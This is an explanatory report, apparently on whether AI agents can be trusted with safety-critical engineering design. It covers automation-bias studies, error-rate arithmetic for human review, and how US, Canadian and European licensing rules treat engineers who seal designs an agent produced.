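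In November 2026, the NRC still described its framework as "generally sufficient" for AI, though some areas could use more guidance. Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) reports a similar view from the agency's Matt Dennis, who added that it is harder to show that an AI system is explainable enough to meet the standards. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025), a set of slides for a September 2025 workshop, reports that the group preferred new guidance to new regulations or no change. Without guidance, applicants and NRC reviewers have difficulty judging whether an application is complete.

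Companies are already using AI in this work. The agendas for the NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* list a 2025 talk by Westinghouse on a machine-learning tool for arranging fuel in a reactor core and a March 2026 talk by the plant operator Constellation on "AI-assisted Nuclear Engineering Workflows".

The separate-checker rule may soon have an alternative. In July 2026, the NRC proposed a voluntary Appendix T that some companies could use instead of Appendix B, with quality requirements graded by risk, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. The most important detail for AI agents is whether the final version still requires someone other than the designer to check the design.

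The same proposal would let plant owners change some safety-analysis methods without prior approval if they follow an NRC-approved programme for verification, validation and uncertainty. The NRC would review the programme instead of each model. This would suit agents, which can build new models quickly, but a weakness in the programme could affect every model checked under it. The NRC's chairman expected the commission to consider the final rule around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

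### Can a company qualify a tool whose output varies?

An agent can give different answers to the same request, because a language model normally chooses its words partly at random. DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, allowed companies to qualify only deterministic tools. The FAA later interpreted this less strictly, allowing a tool's output to vary if the variation did not affect its intended use and the company could show that the output was correct.

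That interpretation is reasonable, because a repeatable tool can still be wrong. A program that models every beam as fixed at both ends will give the same bad answer each time. Human reviewers also vary, and the standards accept them without testing how many errors each one misses.

A company could also use statistics to measure a tool whose output varies, for example by planting defects in code and counting how many an agent finds. If the agent finds all of 299 randomly chosen defects, the company can claim with 95% confidence that the agent misses no more than 1% of defects of that kind. A test with only 20 defects is much less informative, because an agent that misses one defect in ten would still find all 20 about one time in eight.

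The claim covers only defects like the planted ones, but an agent's real work changes with each request. Changing the model or prompt could also invalidate the result, so the company might have to repeat the whole exercise. The comparison with people is also limited, because a model's blind spot can affect every company that uses it, not just the projects one person reviews.

Siddique objects that qualification tests whether a tool's output is correct, but an AI-written list of hazards can leave one out even if every entry is correct. A reviewer who starts from the list may not think of the missing hazard. Siddique therefore proposes qualifying the whole workflow, including the people, instead of the tool.

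For software that could kill, the case against qualifying an agent is stronger at present. An unqualified agent can still search for defects as an extra check, as long as the company doesn't use its findings to drop a required step. Where a check has a definite answer, companies can let the agent's output vary and qualify a deterministic program, such as a proof checker, to check it. For the spoilers, a program can compare the code's behaviour with the expected results, but a person still has to confirm that the requirement means "left or right".

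## Do human reviewers catch what the tools miss?

Human reviewers catch some of the errors that automatic checks miss. But in experiments they are much better at spotting slips than mistakes of understanding, the kind that automatic checks tend to miss. Very little of this evidence comes from engineers reviewing designs, so it is only a rough guide to how well a structural or mechanical engineer would do.

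### How often people accept a wrong answer

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated system's output and overlook evidence against it. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) discuss it using a randomised experiment on 2,784 people. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, recruited the participants online to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions. Each screen showed a table from a company's report and a figure that an AI had supposedly taken from it. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves to control the errors. Each person had seven scored screens, four of which showed a wrong figure.

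Participants judged about two-thirds of the figures correctly. They caught 82% of the slips, such as two confused digits, and about 77% of the figures that came from the wrong cell. They caught only 31% of the figures that were wrong under the definitions printed at the bottom of the screen. The floor beam's wrongly fixed ends are an error of this last kind, because every number in the model looks normal but the model misrepresents the beam.

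Some participants had to enter the right value whenever they rejected a figure. They rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms, and their overall accuracy barely changed. People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics did. A bonus for the most accurate tenth made no clear difference, though it was only 75 pence.

In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), Singh, Sovrano and colleagues asked 385 participants to review code and decide whether to accept a proposed revision. Labelling the revision as human or AI work had no statistically supported effect, but participants accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex. This is a concern for agents' designs, which can be very complex. For example, the agent that redesigned the stent set 1,263 values.

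Other experiments found mixed effects from labelling work as AI-made. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, had 447 Microsoft engineers review the same four pieces of code. A note that the author had used AI did not change their ratings, but they rated identical code higher when the author was supposedly senior. A reviewer might therefore go easier on an agent's design if a senior engineer submits it. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, found some bias against AI among 125 students and professionals. After choosing between two security fixes, some switched to the one that the researchers falsely attributed to a human. Marking a design as an agent's work is useful for the record, but a company shouldn't count on it to make reviewers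 more careful.

People can also rely too much on the tests an agent writes. Enoiu (2026), in *(Over)Reliance on Test Agents in AI-Assisted Software Testing*, lists twelve ways this could happen, such as accepting the agent's expected results on weak grounds or assuming that it will ask for help when it needs to. In one invented scenario, an agent reports no failures in an industrial control system but has tested the inputs only one at a time. Another agent notices that an important combination of inputs hasn't been tested, but this is hard to see in the summary. The paper proposes what to measure but has no data on how often people make these mistakes.

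### Does expertise help?

Experts seem less prone to automation bias when the task resembles their own job. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) compared studies of people who used AI to analyse data. Nine studies found automation bias and four did not, and the evidence was much weaker or absent where specialists did tasks that matched their own work.

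In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public made an identification, saw a recommendation and could then change their answer. The public switched to a wrong recommendation 9.0% of the time and the cadets 3.9%. Both groups ignored correct advice more often than they switched to a wrong recommendation. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions in tutoring, professional tutors also generally followed wrong suggestions less than online recruits did.

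Expertise does not fully protect reviewers, though. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), education experts saw identical student work with a deliberately wrong mark, attributed to either a person or an AI. According to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, more than 1,300 teachers took part, and they were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh mark if they believed an AI had given it. Marking is a teacher's own work, so this is an exception to the pattern.

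No published experiment seems to have measured how often practising structural, mechanical or safety engineers catch errors in an AI agent's work. The closest studies are small or measure something else. *Transformer-Based Interfaces for Mechanical Assembly Design* (2025) describes an experienced gear-train designer who simply took an AI tool's top suggestion. When the tool rated every option equally, he became frustrated and did not fall back on his own judgement. In *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone* (2025), engineers chose among AI-generated designs, and their choices depended on whether they saw pictures or performance figures. The experiment measured how well they chose and did not test whether they noticed errors.

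*Considerations for an Integrated Detector Design at FCC-ee* (2026) gives a more encouraging example, in which a physicist worked with an AI on a detector for a proposed particle collider. By questioning the AI closely, the physicist caught a factor-of-two error and a circular argument in its reasoning. The case shows that an expert can find conceptual mistakes this way, but nobody knows how many the physicist missed.

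### What reviewers say they do

Software developers report being stricter with AI-written work. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, most of whom had reviewed at least ten AI-written changes. Of all respondents, 61.1% said they require more evidence for AI-written changes than for human-written ones. If they still had doubts about a change, 43.9% said they would block it if it was AI-written, compared with 19.4% if it was human-written.

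Respondents also gave less weight to tests. For AI-written changes, 55.2% considered their own reasoning through the critical cases sufficient evidence, compared with 28.5% for human-written ones. Unclear ownership was a reason to pause review of AI-written changes for 29.3% of respondents, about twice the share for human-written ones.

These figures show what reviewers say they do, not how many errors they catch. A reviewer may really demand more evidence and still miss an error in it. Respondents also answered about human work first and AI work second on the same page, which may have exaggerated the difference between their answers.

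Records of what developers actually do are less reassuring. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites one analysis in which many AI-generated changes received no review. In another, of 278,790 review conversations, people went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code than with human-written code. The extra rounds may reflect more careful review or more faults to discuss.

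Engineers in other fields make similar claims. In Omni Calculator's *86% of Engineers in the US Are Using AI* (2026), 89% of the US engineers surveyed said they verify every AI result. That is hard to reconcile with the volume of work agents produce, and the company offers no independent check on the answers.

### The competence shadow

Siddique warned that reviewers may not think of a hazard missing from an AI-written list, named this effect the *competence shadow*, and built a mathematical model of it. The model is theoretical. It uses numbers that Siddique chose as plausible, and nobody has measured them in safety engineering.

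The model has four mechanisms that each reduce the reviewer's ability to find hazards. The examples here apply these mechanisms to the gas vessel.

| Mechanism | Example | Ability kept |
|---|---|---|
| Framing | The agent lists mechanical failures, so the engineer doesn't think of a cleaner entering the vessel | 0.8 |
| Attention | The engineer spends 70% of the effort checking the hazards on the list | 0.3 |
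| Confidence | The engineer thinks of a new hazard but drops it because the agent didn't mention it | 0.7 |
| Time pressure | A manager cuts the analysis from 40 hours to 24 | 0.6 |

Siddique multiplies the four numbers, so the reviewer keeps a share s = 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.10. Let a be the share of hazards that the agent finds, h the share that an engineer would find working alone, and k the number of reviewers. When the agent writes the analysis and people then review it, the expected share of hazards found is:

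Q = a + (1 − a)[1 − (1 − sh)ᵏ]

If the agent finds 65% of the hazards and a single engineer working alone would find 85%, the result is:

Q = 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85 = 0.68

The engineer's additions to the agent's list raise the share of hazards found by only three percentage points, and the two together find fewer hazards than the engineer would have alone. Siddique compares this serial arrangement with three other ways of dividing the work.

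| Arrangement | How it works | Hazards found |
|---|---|---|
| Serial | The agent writes the analysis and an engineer reviews it | 68% |
| Independent | Three engineers and the agent work separately, and a lead analyst combines the results | 88% |
| Agent as assistant | Engineers do the analysis, and the agent handles formatting and cross-references | 84% |
| Engineer first | An engineer writes the analysis, and the agent then looks for gaps | 90% |

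The comparison is not quite fair, because the independent arrangement has three engineers and the serial arrangement has one. With three reviewers, the serial formula gives 73%, still the lowest figure in the table.

Under the same assumptions, an agent would have to find 84% of the hazards by itself before serial review matched the engineer working alone. Siddique gives this threshold as 74%, but that does not follow from the paper's formula.

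The model's weakest assumption is that an engineer with 30% of their effort left for new hazards has 30% of their ability to find them, but the first few hours of a search usually turn up more than the last few. If the engineer kept about two-thirds of their ability instead of a tenth, serial review would break even in this example. The true figure could be higher or lower than two-thirds.

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) takes a more optimistic view, in which an accident happens only if the person and the AI both miss the same hazard. If a person finds 80% of hazards, an AI finds 70% and their misses are unrelated, together they miss only 6%. This calculation assumes that the person searches just as well after reading the AI's answer, which Siddique doubts. Some evidence supports this doubt. In a field experiment with 758 consultants, which the paper cites, AI assistance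 lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's abilities.

### How many errors get through

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 design decisions that need approval, and 2% of them are wrong. Automatic checks catch 70% of the 20 errors, leaving 6. If reviewers catch half of those, 3 errors reach the finished designs. These numbers are illustrative, but how many errors reach the finished designs depends on how many the reviewers catch.

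At ten minutes each, 1,000 decisions would take a reviewer 167 hours, or about four working weeks. MarkovSim stopped for a decision from its AI proxy engineer about 7.4 times per run, so at that rate 1,000 decisions would cover only about 135 small simulations.

Halving the review time would raise the number of errors that get past review from 3 to about 4.2, if a reviewer has the same chance of finding each remaining error in every minute. A full review misses half of the errors, so a review half as long would miss √0.5, or about 71%, of them. The table also shows the effects of two other changes.

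| Situation | Errors that escape |
|---|---|
| Original example | 3.0 |
| Half the review time | 4.2 |
| Reviewers catch 31% of what the tools miss | 4.1 |
| Twice as many decisions, same total review time | 8.5 |

The third row uses the rate at which Beck and colleagues' participants caught conceptual errors. That rate may be more realistic than 50%, because the tools will already have removed many of the easy errors. The last row is the most worrying for a company that adopts agents to produce more work. Doubling the output with the same reviewers nearly triples the number of errors that escape, because there are twice as many errors and reviewers can give each decision only half the attention.

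It is uncertain whether spending more time helps reviewers catch more errors. In the emissions experiment, the simple correlation between time and accuracy was close to zero. After allowing for other factors, Beck and colleagues found that people who spent longer missed fewer errors but also rejected more correct figures. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, notes that earlier studies conflict on whether time pressure increases automation bias, and that the effect may depend on the task. A company that plans to shorten its reviews should measure the effect on its own work.

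Errors will also be much rarer in practice than in most experiments. Beck and colleagues' participants saw wrong figures on four of the seven scored screens. In the example here, the tools pass 986 decisions and only 6 are wrong, so a reviewer sees about 163 good decisions for each bad one. Staying suspicious is hard under those conditions, and real reviewers may do worse than the participants.

### Judging before seeing the agent's answer

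A reviewer who forms an opinion before seeing the agent's can't be misled by it while doing so. This remedy has the best experimental support, although none of the experiments involved design review. In *AI Knows Best?*, people who saw no AI suggestion made fewer mistakes than people who did, on the questions the AI got wrong. Siddique also cites research showing that people rely less on AI when the procedure makes them think before accepting its advice.

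The studies of cadets and pathologists are weaker evidence than they might seem. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), participants estimated the proportion of tumour cells on 20 slides, first alone and then with an AI's help. This lets researchers count how often people abandon a right answer, but because everyone judged alone first, the experiment can't show how much doing so helped. People who have already committed to an answer may also be more likely to reject correct advice, which was the more common mistake among the cadets.

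Engineers can't redo a whole design before reviewing it, but they can write down the few facts that matter most. For the gas vessel, the reviewer could read the owner's order and note the maximum pressure, the contents and the expected loads before opening the agent's list of assumptions. A reviewer who has just written down 12 bar is unlikely to accept an assumption of 10 bar. For a hazard analysis, an engineer could spend an hour listing hazards and then ask the agent to find gaps in the list, as in Siddique's engineer-first arrangement.

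### A separate hand calculation

A rough calculation can expose an error in the agent's model, as with the floor beam. The evidence that engineers catch errors this way is mostly observational. *Exploring Challenges and Opportunities to Support Designers in Learning to Co-create* (2023) describes designers who used an AI tool to shape an engine bracket. Some anchored the bracket in so many places that the loads had no effect. Several understood and solved the problem after sketching the forces and supports and explaining them to themselves.

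The sketch probably helped because it made the designers think about what the model represented, which is where Beck and colleagues' participants did worst. Nobody seems to have tested how many more errors engineers catch with a hand calculation than without one. Still, the calculation takes a few minutes and is worth doing for any result that decides whether a design passes. According to Omni Calculator, 52% of the engineers surveyed already use quick estimates to check AI results.

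The reviewer has to take the inputs from the original request, not from the agent's report.

### Review sized to risk

Spending the same time on every decision wastes attention on harmless ones. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 decisions could cause serious injury, and errors are equally common in both groups. With equal review, reviewers miss about 0.3 errors among the dangerous decisions and 2.7 among the rest. If the company gives each dangerous decision four times the normal review time, it has to cut the time for each of the others to two-thirds of normal to keep the total the same. Under the earlier assumption about time, reviewers then miss about 0.04 errors among the dangerous decisions and 3.4 among the rest.

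The company ends up with slightly more errors overall but only about an eighth as many dangerous ones, which is usually a better result. The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that a reviewer with enough time will find almost anything, and extra hours won't help someone who doesn't know that a load is missing. For the most dangerous decisions, adding a second reviewer with different expertise may help more than giving the same person longer.

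Engineers already match checking to risk. The British scale for temporary works, for example, sets how independent the checker should be. But experiments have not measured how many errors this approach prevents in agents' work. Singh and colleagues' result suggests that the level of checking should depend on the complexity of the work as well as the harm an error could cause. A company could also ask the agent to break a complex design into smaller pieces, provided that someone still reviews how they fit together.

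### Planted errors and easier rejection

A company can measure its reviewers by secretly putting known errors into some of the work, as researchers routinely do. Three of the four pieces of code in Butler and colleagues' experiment contained planted bugs, and some engineers left no comment on them, which a company that tracks only approvals would not have noticed. The researchers then began to require at least one comment per review.

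These experiments used planted errors to measure reviewers and did not test whether knowing about the errors keeps people alert. The method is sound if the planted errors resemble the ones that the tools miss. Wrong supports or a misread maximum pressure would be much better tests than a mistyped digit. The company also needs to plant enough errors, because a reviewer who finds 12 of 20 has a measured rate of 60%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. Someone must keep a list of the planted errors and remove every one before release.

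Beck and colleagues' result suggests that the review form should let reviewers reject a design with one line of explanation, without having to work out the right answer first. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that people followed AI advice more appropriately when the system showed how confident it was or asked them questions. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that, among clinicians, letting the AI withhold its answer reduced the overall harm from automation bias but led to more missed cases.

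A company could try these changes one at a time and plant errors to see whether its reviewers catch more of them. It could then replace the assumed 50% detection rate with its own and work out how many decisions its reviewers can handle before they miss too many errors.

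## Can an engineer take responsibility for a design that an agent made?

An engineer who signs an agent's design becomes responsible for it, but US licensing rules limit which designs an engineer may sign. Licensing boards agree that using AI doesn't reduce an engineer's responsibility. They have said much less about how involved the engineer must be in the work before signing, and a careful review of the finished design may not be enough.

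### What a seal states

In the United States, each state licenses its own professional engineers, who mark drawings, calculations and reports with a personal seal and signature. *What a PE Says with their Signature and Stamp* (2023), a guide from the National Society of Professional Engineers, describes the seal as a legal statement that the engineer had responsible charge of the work. The seal also certifies that the work is competent and meets the profession's standard of care, meaning the skill that similar engineers ordinarily use. It is not a guarantee, and under the *Professional Engineers Act* (2025) in California's Business and Professions Code, an engineer who "certifies" something gives a professional opinion, not a warranty.

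The usual definition of responsible charge comes from NCEES's *Model Law* (2023), a template for state laws from the national council of licensing boards. As NSPE's *Responsible Charge* quotes it, the term means "direct control and personal supervision of engineering work". NSPE, a professional society whose positions aren't law, adds that the engineer must take an active part from conception to completion, and must either make the engineering decisions personally or direct and control the others who make them. Under NSPE's position, an engineer who only reviews documents after they are prepared, with no part in developing the design, is not in responsible charge.

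State rules differ. *Responsible Charge*, in the California Code of Regulations, requires that an engineer makes "or reviews and approves" the engineering decisions before anyone carries them out. These are decisions that could create a hazard to life, health, property or public welfare, such as which alternatives to compare, which materials to use and how to test the result.

California also has a test of whether the signer was really in charge. The signer must be able to answer questions about the engineering decisions from licensed engineers competent in the same field, in enough detail to leave little doubt about the signer's technical knowledge of the work. The signer must show that they made or approved each decision and knew enough to do so, but they don't have to win an argument about it.

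Suppose an agent chooses an IPE 330 for the six-metre floor beam from earlier, and an engineer seals the drawing. A colleague might ask why the ends are free to rotate, where the load of 30 kilonewtons per metre came from, and what would happen if the owner stored archives on the floor. An engineer who has read only the agent's conclusion can't answer, but one who understands the design can explain that the sag grows in proportion to the load and reaches the 24-millimetre limit at about 35 kilonewtons per metre.

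*Responsible Charge*, in the Oregon Administrative Rules, lists actions that show control, including setting the method of work and the quality controls, communicating with clients, reviewing calculations and correcting errors. An engineer who chose the checks in a harness and corrected the errors those checks found could cite several of these actions.

### An engineer, a report and a set of plans

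NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* gives the opinion of the society's Board of Ethical Review in Case 24-2. A client asked Engineer A, an experienced environmental engineer, to write a report on a groundwater contaminant and analyse monitoring data from a site. The client also wanted plans and specifications for changes to the site's groundwater infrastructure. Engineer A's mentor, who used to check Engineer A's reports, had recently retired.

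Engineer A gave the client's information to an AI program, which drafted the report after a few prompts. Engineer A then checked key facts against journal articles, searched online for copied phrases and reworded some passages. Engineer A sealed the draft and sent it to the client without mentioning AI. The client was satisfied apart from minor edits, but thought the introduction was so polished that the report read as if two people had written it.

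Engineer A drafted the plans with a new AI drafting tool, without having used it before. This time Engineer A gave them only a cursory review and made a few adjustments for the site. The client found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and left out key safety features required by local regulations.

The Board reached three conclusions:

1. Using AI for the report was partly ethical. Engineer A was competent and checked the text thoroughly, but had put the client's private information into the AI program without permission and had left out necessary technical citations.
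2. Using AI for the plans was not unethical in itself. Engineer A acted unethically by failing to maintain responsible charge over the tool and its output before sealing the plans.
3. Engineer A had no professional or ethical duty to tell the client about the AI, unless the contract required it. Engineers should still consider disclosure when AI plays a significant role.

The opinion is unclear about whether a more thorough review of the plans would have been enough. The Board accepted that the report was under Engineer A's "direction and control" because of a thorough check after the AI had drafted it. It called the review of the plans insufficient, which suggests that a thorough one might have been enough. But it also quoted NSPE's position that reviewing work after it has been prepared is not responsible charge.

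A possible explanation is that the report's introduction mostly gathered known facts, which a reader can check one at a time. Plans also contain choices, and someone who checks each dimension may never ask why the design is laid out that way. The Board did not make this distinction.

### What US licensing boards have said

The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors' *Policy Advisory Opinion Regarding The Use of Artificial Intelligence Software by Licensees* (2024) treats AI as a tool like any other software. Engineers may use it if they review the output for completeness, accuracy and consistency with accepted engineering principles. They should also protect clients' data and already be competent to do the project. The board decided that its existing rules were adequate. The opinion does not discuss how involved an engineer must be before the AI produces its output.

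Zana Raybon, the executive director of Florida's engineering board, is less confident that the old rules fit. Raybon writes that Florida's framework was not built for AI, and asks whether an engineer can truly "review and approve" something an algorithm produced. Raybon restates the law, under which only a licensed engineer in responsible charge can take responsibility, but does not answer the question. The Texas approach works well for a tool that calculates a load, but it is harder to apply to an agent that lays out a whole frame, because the output contains many decisions that no engineer made.

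NCEES (2025) adopted a position statement on AI. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors' *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying* (2026) reproduces it. Under the statement, licensed engineers keep ultimate responsibility for decisions, must oversee and validate all critical processes, and must independently check AI output before using it. NCEES also asks state boards to write more specific rules. Idaho's board sent the statement to licensees for their awareness but explained that it was not part of Idaho law.

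*Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), from North Carolina's licensing board, is the strictest of these documents. An engineer who uses AI must supervise the work in progress as well as the final product, control the input data and keep detailed records. The engineer must also be "capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program".

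### Why review may come too late

The problem for an engineer who receives a finished design from an agent follows from three statements:

1. An engineer may seal only work done under the engineer's responsible charge.
2. Reviewing documents after their preparation, with no part in developing the design, is not responsible charge.
3. An agent can make most of the design decisions before a person sees any of them.

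If all three are true, an engineer who only reviews an agent's finished design can't properly seal it, however good the review is.

The second statement is the most disputed. It is NSPE's position, and North Carolina's guidelines support it because they require supervision during the work. In California, a review might be enough, but it has to cover the decisions and not just the drawings. A drawing shows the size of a beam but not the load the agent assumed or the options it rejected. The engineer therefore needs those assumptions and rejected options as well as the final design.

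Whether the third statement is true depends on how a company uses the agent. It was true of the stent, but it would be false for an agent that had to ask an engineer about every important choice.

NSPE's position guards against "plan-stamping", in which an engineer seals work that someone else designed. NSPE has considered public agencies that make most of the design decisions and pay outside engineers to prepare the drawings. It concluded that the outside engineers should not have to seal those drawings, and that it would be more appropriate for the agencies' own engineers to seal them.

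SGH and Donovan Hatem's *Seven Questions on AI* (2024) points out that AI is not a person, so it can't legally assume a design professional's responsibility or make the statement that a seal represents. Only a licensed engineer who has been involved enough in an agent's design can seal it.

The rules for replacing an engineer partway through a project weaken the argument, because they let an engineer take charge of decisions that began with someone else. California lets a "successor licensee" take responsible charge of another engineer's project. The successor must exercise the same control, accept responsibility for the decisions and be able to answer the same questions. Under NSPE's guide, the new engineer should review all the calculations, put together a complete file and be able to endorse the design.

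The comparison isn't exact, because the first engineer was also licensed and, in California, generally remains responsible for the original work. No licensed engineer is already responsible for an agent's decisions. Still, the successor's procedure is a sensible minimum for a design that an agent has already finished. It might take an hour for one floor beam, but for a design as complex as the stent, it could take up much of the time the agent saved.

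### How much does the engineer have to do?

Setting the constraints is arguably enough for an engineer to take responsibility for a design when those constraints leave little to decide, as when an agent picks a beam from a catalogue for a given load, supports and sag limit. The argument is weaker for the stent, because its limits did not cover the crimping force. NSPE's Board tells engineers to set guidelines and constraints for AI, but it also expects them to challenge the recommendations and understand the results before accepting them.

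An engineer has a better basis for sealing a design if they approve the agent's plan and settle important choices along the way, because they then take part in developing the design. MarkovSim's stops for review could be used for this. But the plan has to include the important decisions. "Size the beam to the code" leaves the agent to choose the supports and the load, so the plan would also need to specify these, for example as "both ends free to rotate, 30 kilonewtons per metre".

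Under California's definition, the engineer has to make or approve decisions that could create a hazard. An agent could therefore arrange the views on a drawing without asking, but it should ask the engineer about the supports.

An engineer who helped to make the design decisions can no longer check them independently. Engineers and Geoscientists BC, the regulator in British Columbia, reminds engineers in its advisory *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Professional Practice* (2024) that high-risk work needs an independent review by a separate professional. A company that uses an agent for a dangerous design should therefore plan for at least two engineers, one to direct the agent and one to check the result.

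The engineer might also point out that they could redo the key calculations. North Carolina requires something like this, but its wording can be read in two ways. If "reproducing the output" means arriving at the same design, the rule would forbid many designs that are valuable because an agent searched more options than a person could. Nobody could choose the same 1,263 values for the stent by hand, for example. A more practical reading is that the engineer must be able to reproduce the results that show the design is acceptable, such as by simulating the final shape without the agent's help.

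British Columbia's regulator is more flexible. It lists several questions to consider when assessing the risk, including whether the engineer could have produced the same result by conventional methods.

Redoing a calculation can show that a beam is strong enough, but it doesn't show that the engineer had any part in choosing it. It therefore helps more with answering California's questions than with meeting NSPE's demand for involvement. The table gives the likely outcome for three ways of working, based on the wording of each text. No board seems to have ruled on any of them.

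| What the engineer does | NSPE's position | California's regulation | North Carolina's guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews only the finished design | Not enough | Possibly enough, if the review covers the decisions | Not enough |
| Sets constraints, then reviews the finished design | Doubtful | Possibly enough, on the same condition | Doubtful |
| Sets constraints, approves the plan, settles important choices during the work and reviews the result | Probably enough | Probably enough | Probably enough, if the engineer can also reproduce the output |

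A company could try California's test before the engineer seals a design, instead of waiting for a complaint. A colleague in the same field would spend half an hour asking about the main decisions, and the engineer would answer without consulting the agent. If the engineer's only explanation is often that the agent made the choice, the design isn't ready to be sealed.

### Is an agent more like a junior engineer or a calculator?

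Alberta's regulator, APEGA, tells engineers to treat AI results no differently from those of software, calculators or lookup tables, and to confirm that the results are accurate and appropriate (*Guidance for Registrants Regarding the Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools*, 2025). NSPE's Board instead compares responsible use of AI with directing an engineering intern.

The comparison with software fits an agent that only does a calculation the engineer has specified. A finite-element program computes stresses from the supports and loads that its user enters, so the user still makes the engineering decisions. NSPE's Board accepted this arrangement long ago in Case 90-6, when it found that engineers could ethically seal documents made with computer-aided drafting and design, whether they prepared the documents themselves or directed other engineers who did.

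An agent that chooses the supports is doing the job of the person who uses the program. The comparison with a junior engineer then fits better, so the engineer should supervise the agent while it works. British Columbia's rules on direct supervision require an engineer to know about a subordinate's work and be actively involved in it before taking responsibility for it. If the subordinate used AI, the engineer must take the same care as when using AI directly.

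But an agent is not legally a junior engineer. California's Professional Engineers Act defines a subordinate as a *person* who assists a registered engineer. NSPE allows "others" to make engineering decisions under the engineer's control. If "others" also means only people, the engineer has to adopt each of the agent's engineering decisions as their own. Unlike a junior engineer, an agent also has no career to protect.

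NSPE's guide warns engineers not to trust contributors' technical abilities without confirming them. This part of supervision is easier with an agent than with a new graduate, because a company can give an agent a hundred problems with known answers in an afternoon. The results apply only to that version of the agent and to similar problems.

Under either comparison, an engineer still needs the knowledge to judge the result. In Case 98-3, an engineer bought a CD-ROM whose advertisement promised that anyone could design a highway by pointing and clicking, then offered design and construction services without experience in the field. NSPE's Board found this unethical. Agents can do far more than that disc, so the temptation to take on unfamiliar work is greater. NCEES and the boards in Texas and North Carolina tell engineers not to use AI for work outside their competence.

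### Guidance in Canada and Europe

British Columbia's advisory also states that engineers should not rely on AI output where safety is at stake unless they understand the processes and reasoning behind it. Read literally, this would exclude every agent based on a large language model, because nobody can fully trace how such a model reaches an answer. Ontario's regulator has adopted the advisory as a guideline.

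PEGNL's *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026), a newer document from the regulator in Newfoundland and Labrador, deals with this problem more realistically. It accepts that users may be unable to verify the internal logic of a language model, and calls for more human oversight and independent review to compensate. Engineers must verify AI-generated designs and calculations independently, using traditional methods or professional judgement. They must also test the tool on problems with known answers and find out where it fails.

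When an agent made the design, these demands are more useful than requiring the engineer to understand the agent's reasoning. An engineer can use a formula to check how far a beam sags without knowing how the model chose the beam. But the phrase "or professional judgement" is a weak point, because it could allow an engineer to approve a result that merely looks right. The experiments on reviewers suggest that people are poor at catching conceptual errors this way.

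Both Canadian regulators also want records. PEGNL requires engineers to record the AI tool's version, what it contributed and how they validated the results. In British Columbia, engineers must keep project documents for at least ten years after a project ends. When AI makes design decisions, engineers must document its use as they would their own calculations. A harness's logs can supply much of this, but they don't show what the engineer considered, so the engineer should also write down why they approved the main decisions.

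The *Advice Note on AI* (2026) from the federation Engineers Europe also concludes that engineers remain responsible for the final decision, and that AI-assisted work must meet the usual ethical and safety standards. Britain has no general licence to practise engineering, so it has no direct equivalent of the American seal. No British body appears to have issued a rule on AI-made designs as specific as North Carolina's.

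### Does the client have to know?

Whether an engineer must disclose the use of AI depends on where they work. NSPE's Board found no general duty to disclose, but it argued that AI had fundamentally shaped both of Engineer A's documents and that this warranted disclosure under the code's rule on giving credit for engineering work. British Columbia has no explicit disclosure rule, though its regulator tells engineers to assess the risks of using AI and consider sharing them with the client.

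PEGNL requires engineers in Newfoundland and Labrador to tell clients when AI influences a project's outcome, timeline or cost, so that clients can give informed consent. Reports must identify the tools, the data sources and the steps taken to verify the results. Contracts should also state who owns AI-generated material and who is liable for AI-influenced work.

PEGNL requires engineers to disclose AI that materially influences the work, which is a reasonable compromise between a general duty to disclose AI and no duty at all. Engineers don't announce every program they use, and a client gains little from learning that AI corrected the grammar. But a client who knows that an agent made design decisions can ask who checked the supports, pay for a second opinion or refuse to let the agent process confidential data.

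Disclosure should not replace any of the checking, since a note about AI use did not change the Microsoft reviewers' ratings.

### Complaints and discipline

No licensing board appears to have publicly disciplined an engineer over an AI-made design, but regulators are preparing for complaints. PEGNL's complaints committee will consider whether the engineer checked the tool's supplier, verified the output, supervised the work and disclosed the use of AI. Engineers can't use faulty software as a defence.

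In NCEES's *Licensure Exchange* (2026), Chantell Cornett, a public member of Arizona's licensing board, proposes that investigators ask more than whether an engineer used AI. They should also ask whether it was the right tool, whether the engineer used it properly and with oversight, and whether the engineer accepted full responsibility for the output. Cornett sums up the approach as "supervise your intern, monitor your AI". This is a personal view, not NCEES policy. Cornett also recommends that firms start with administrative tasks, so that they learn to use AI before using it on work that needs a seal.

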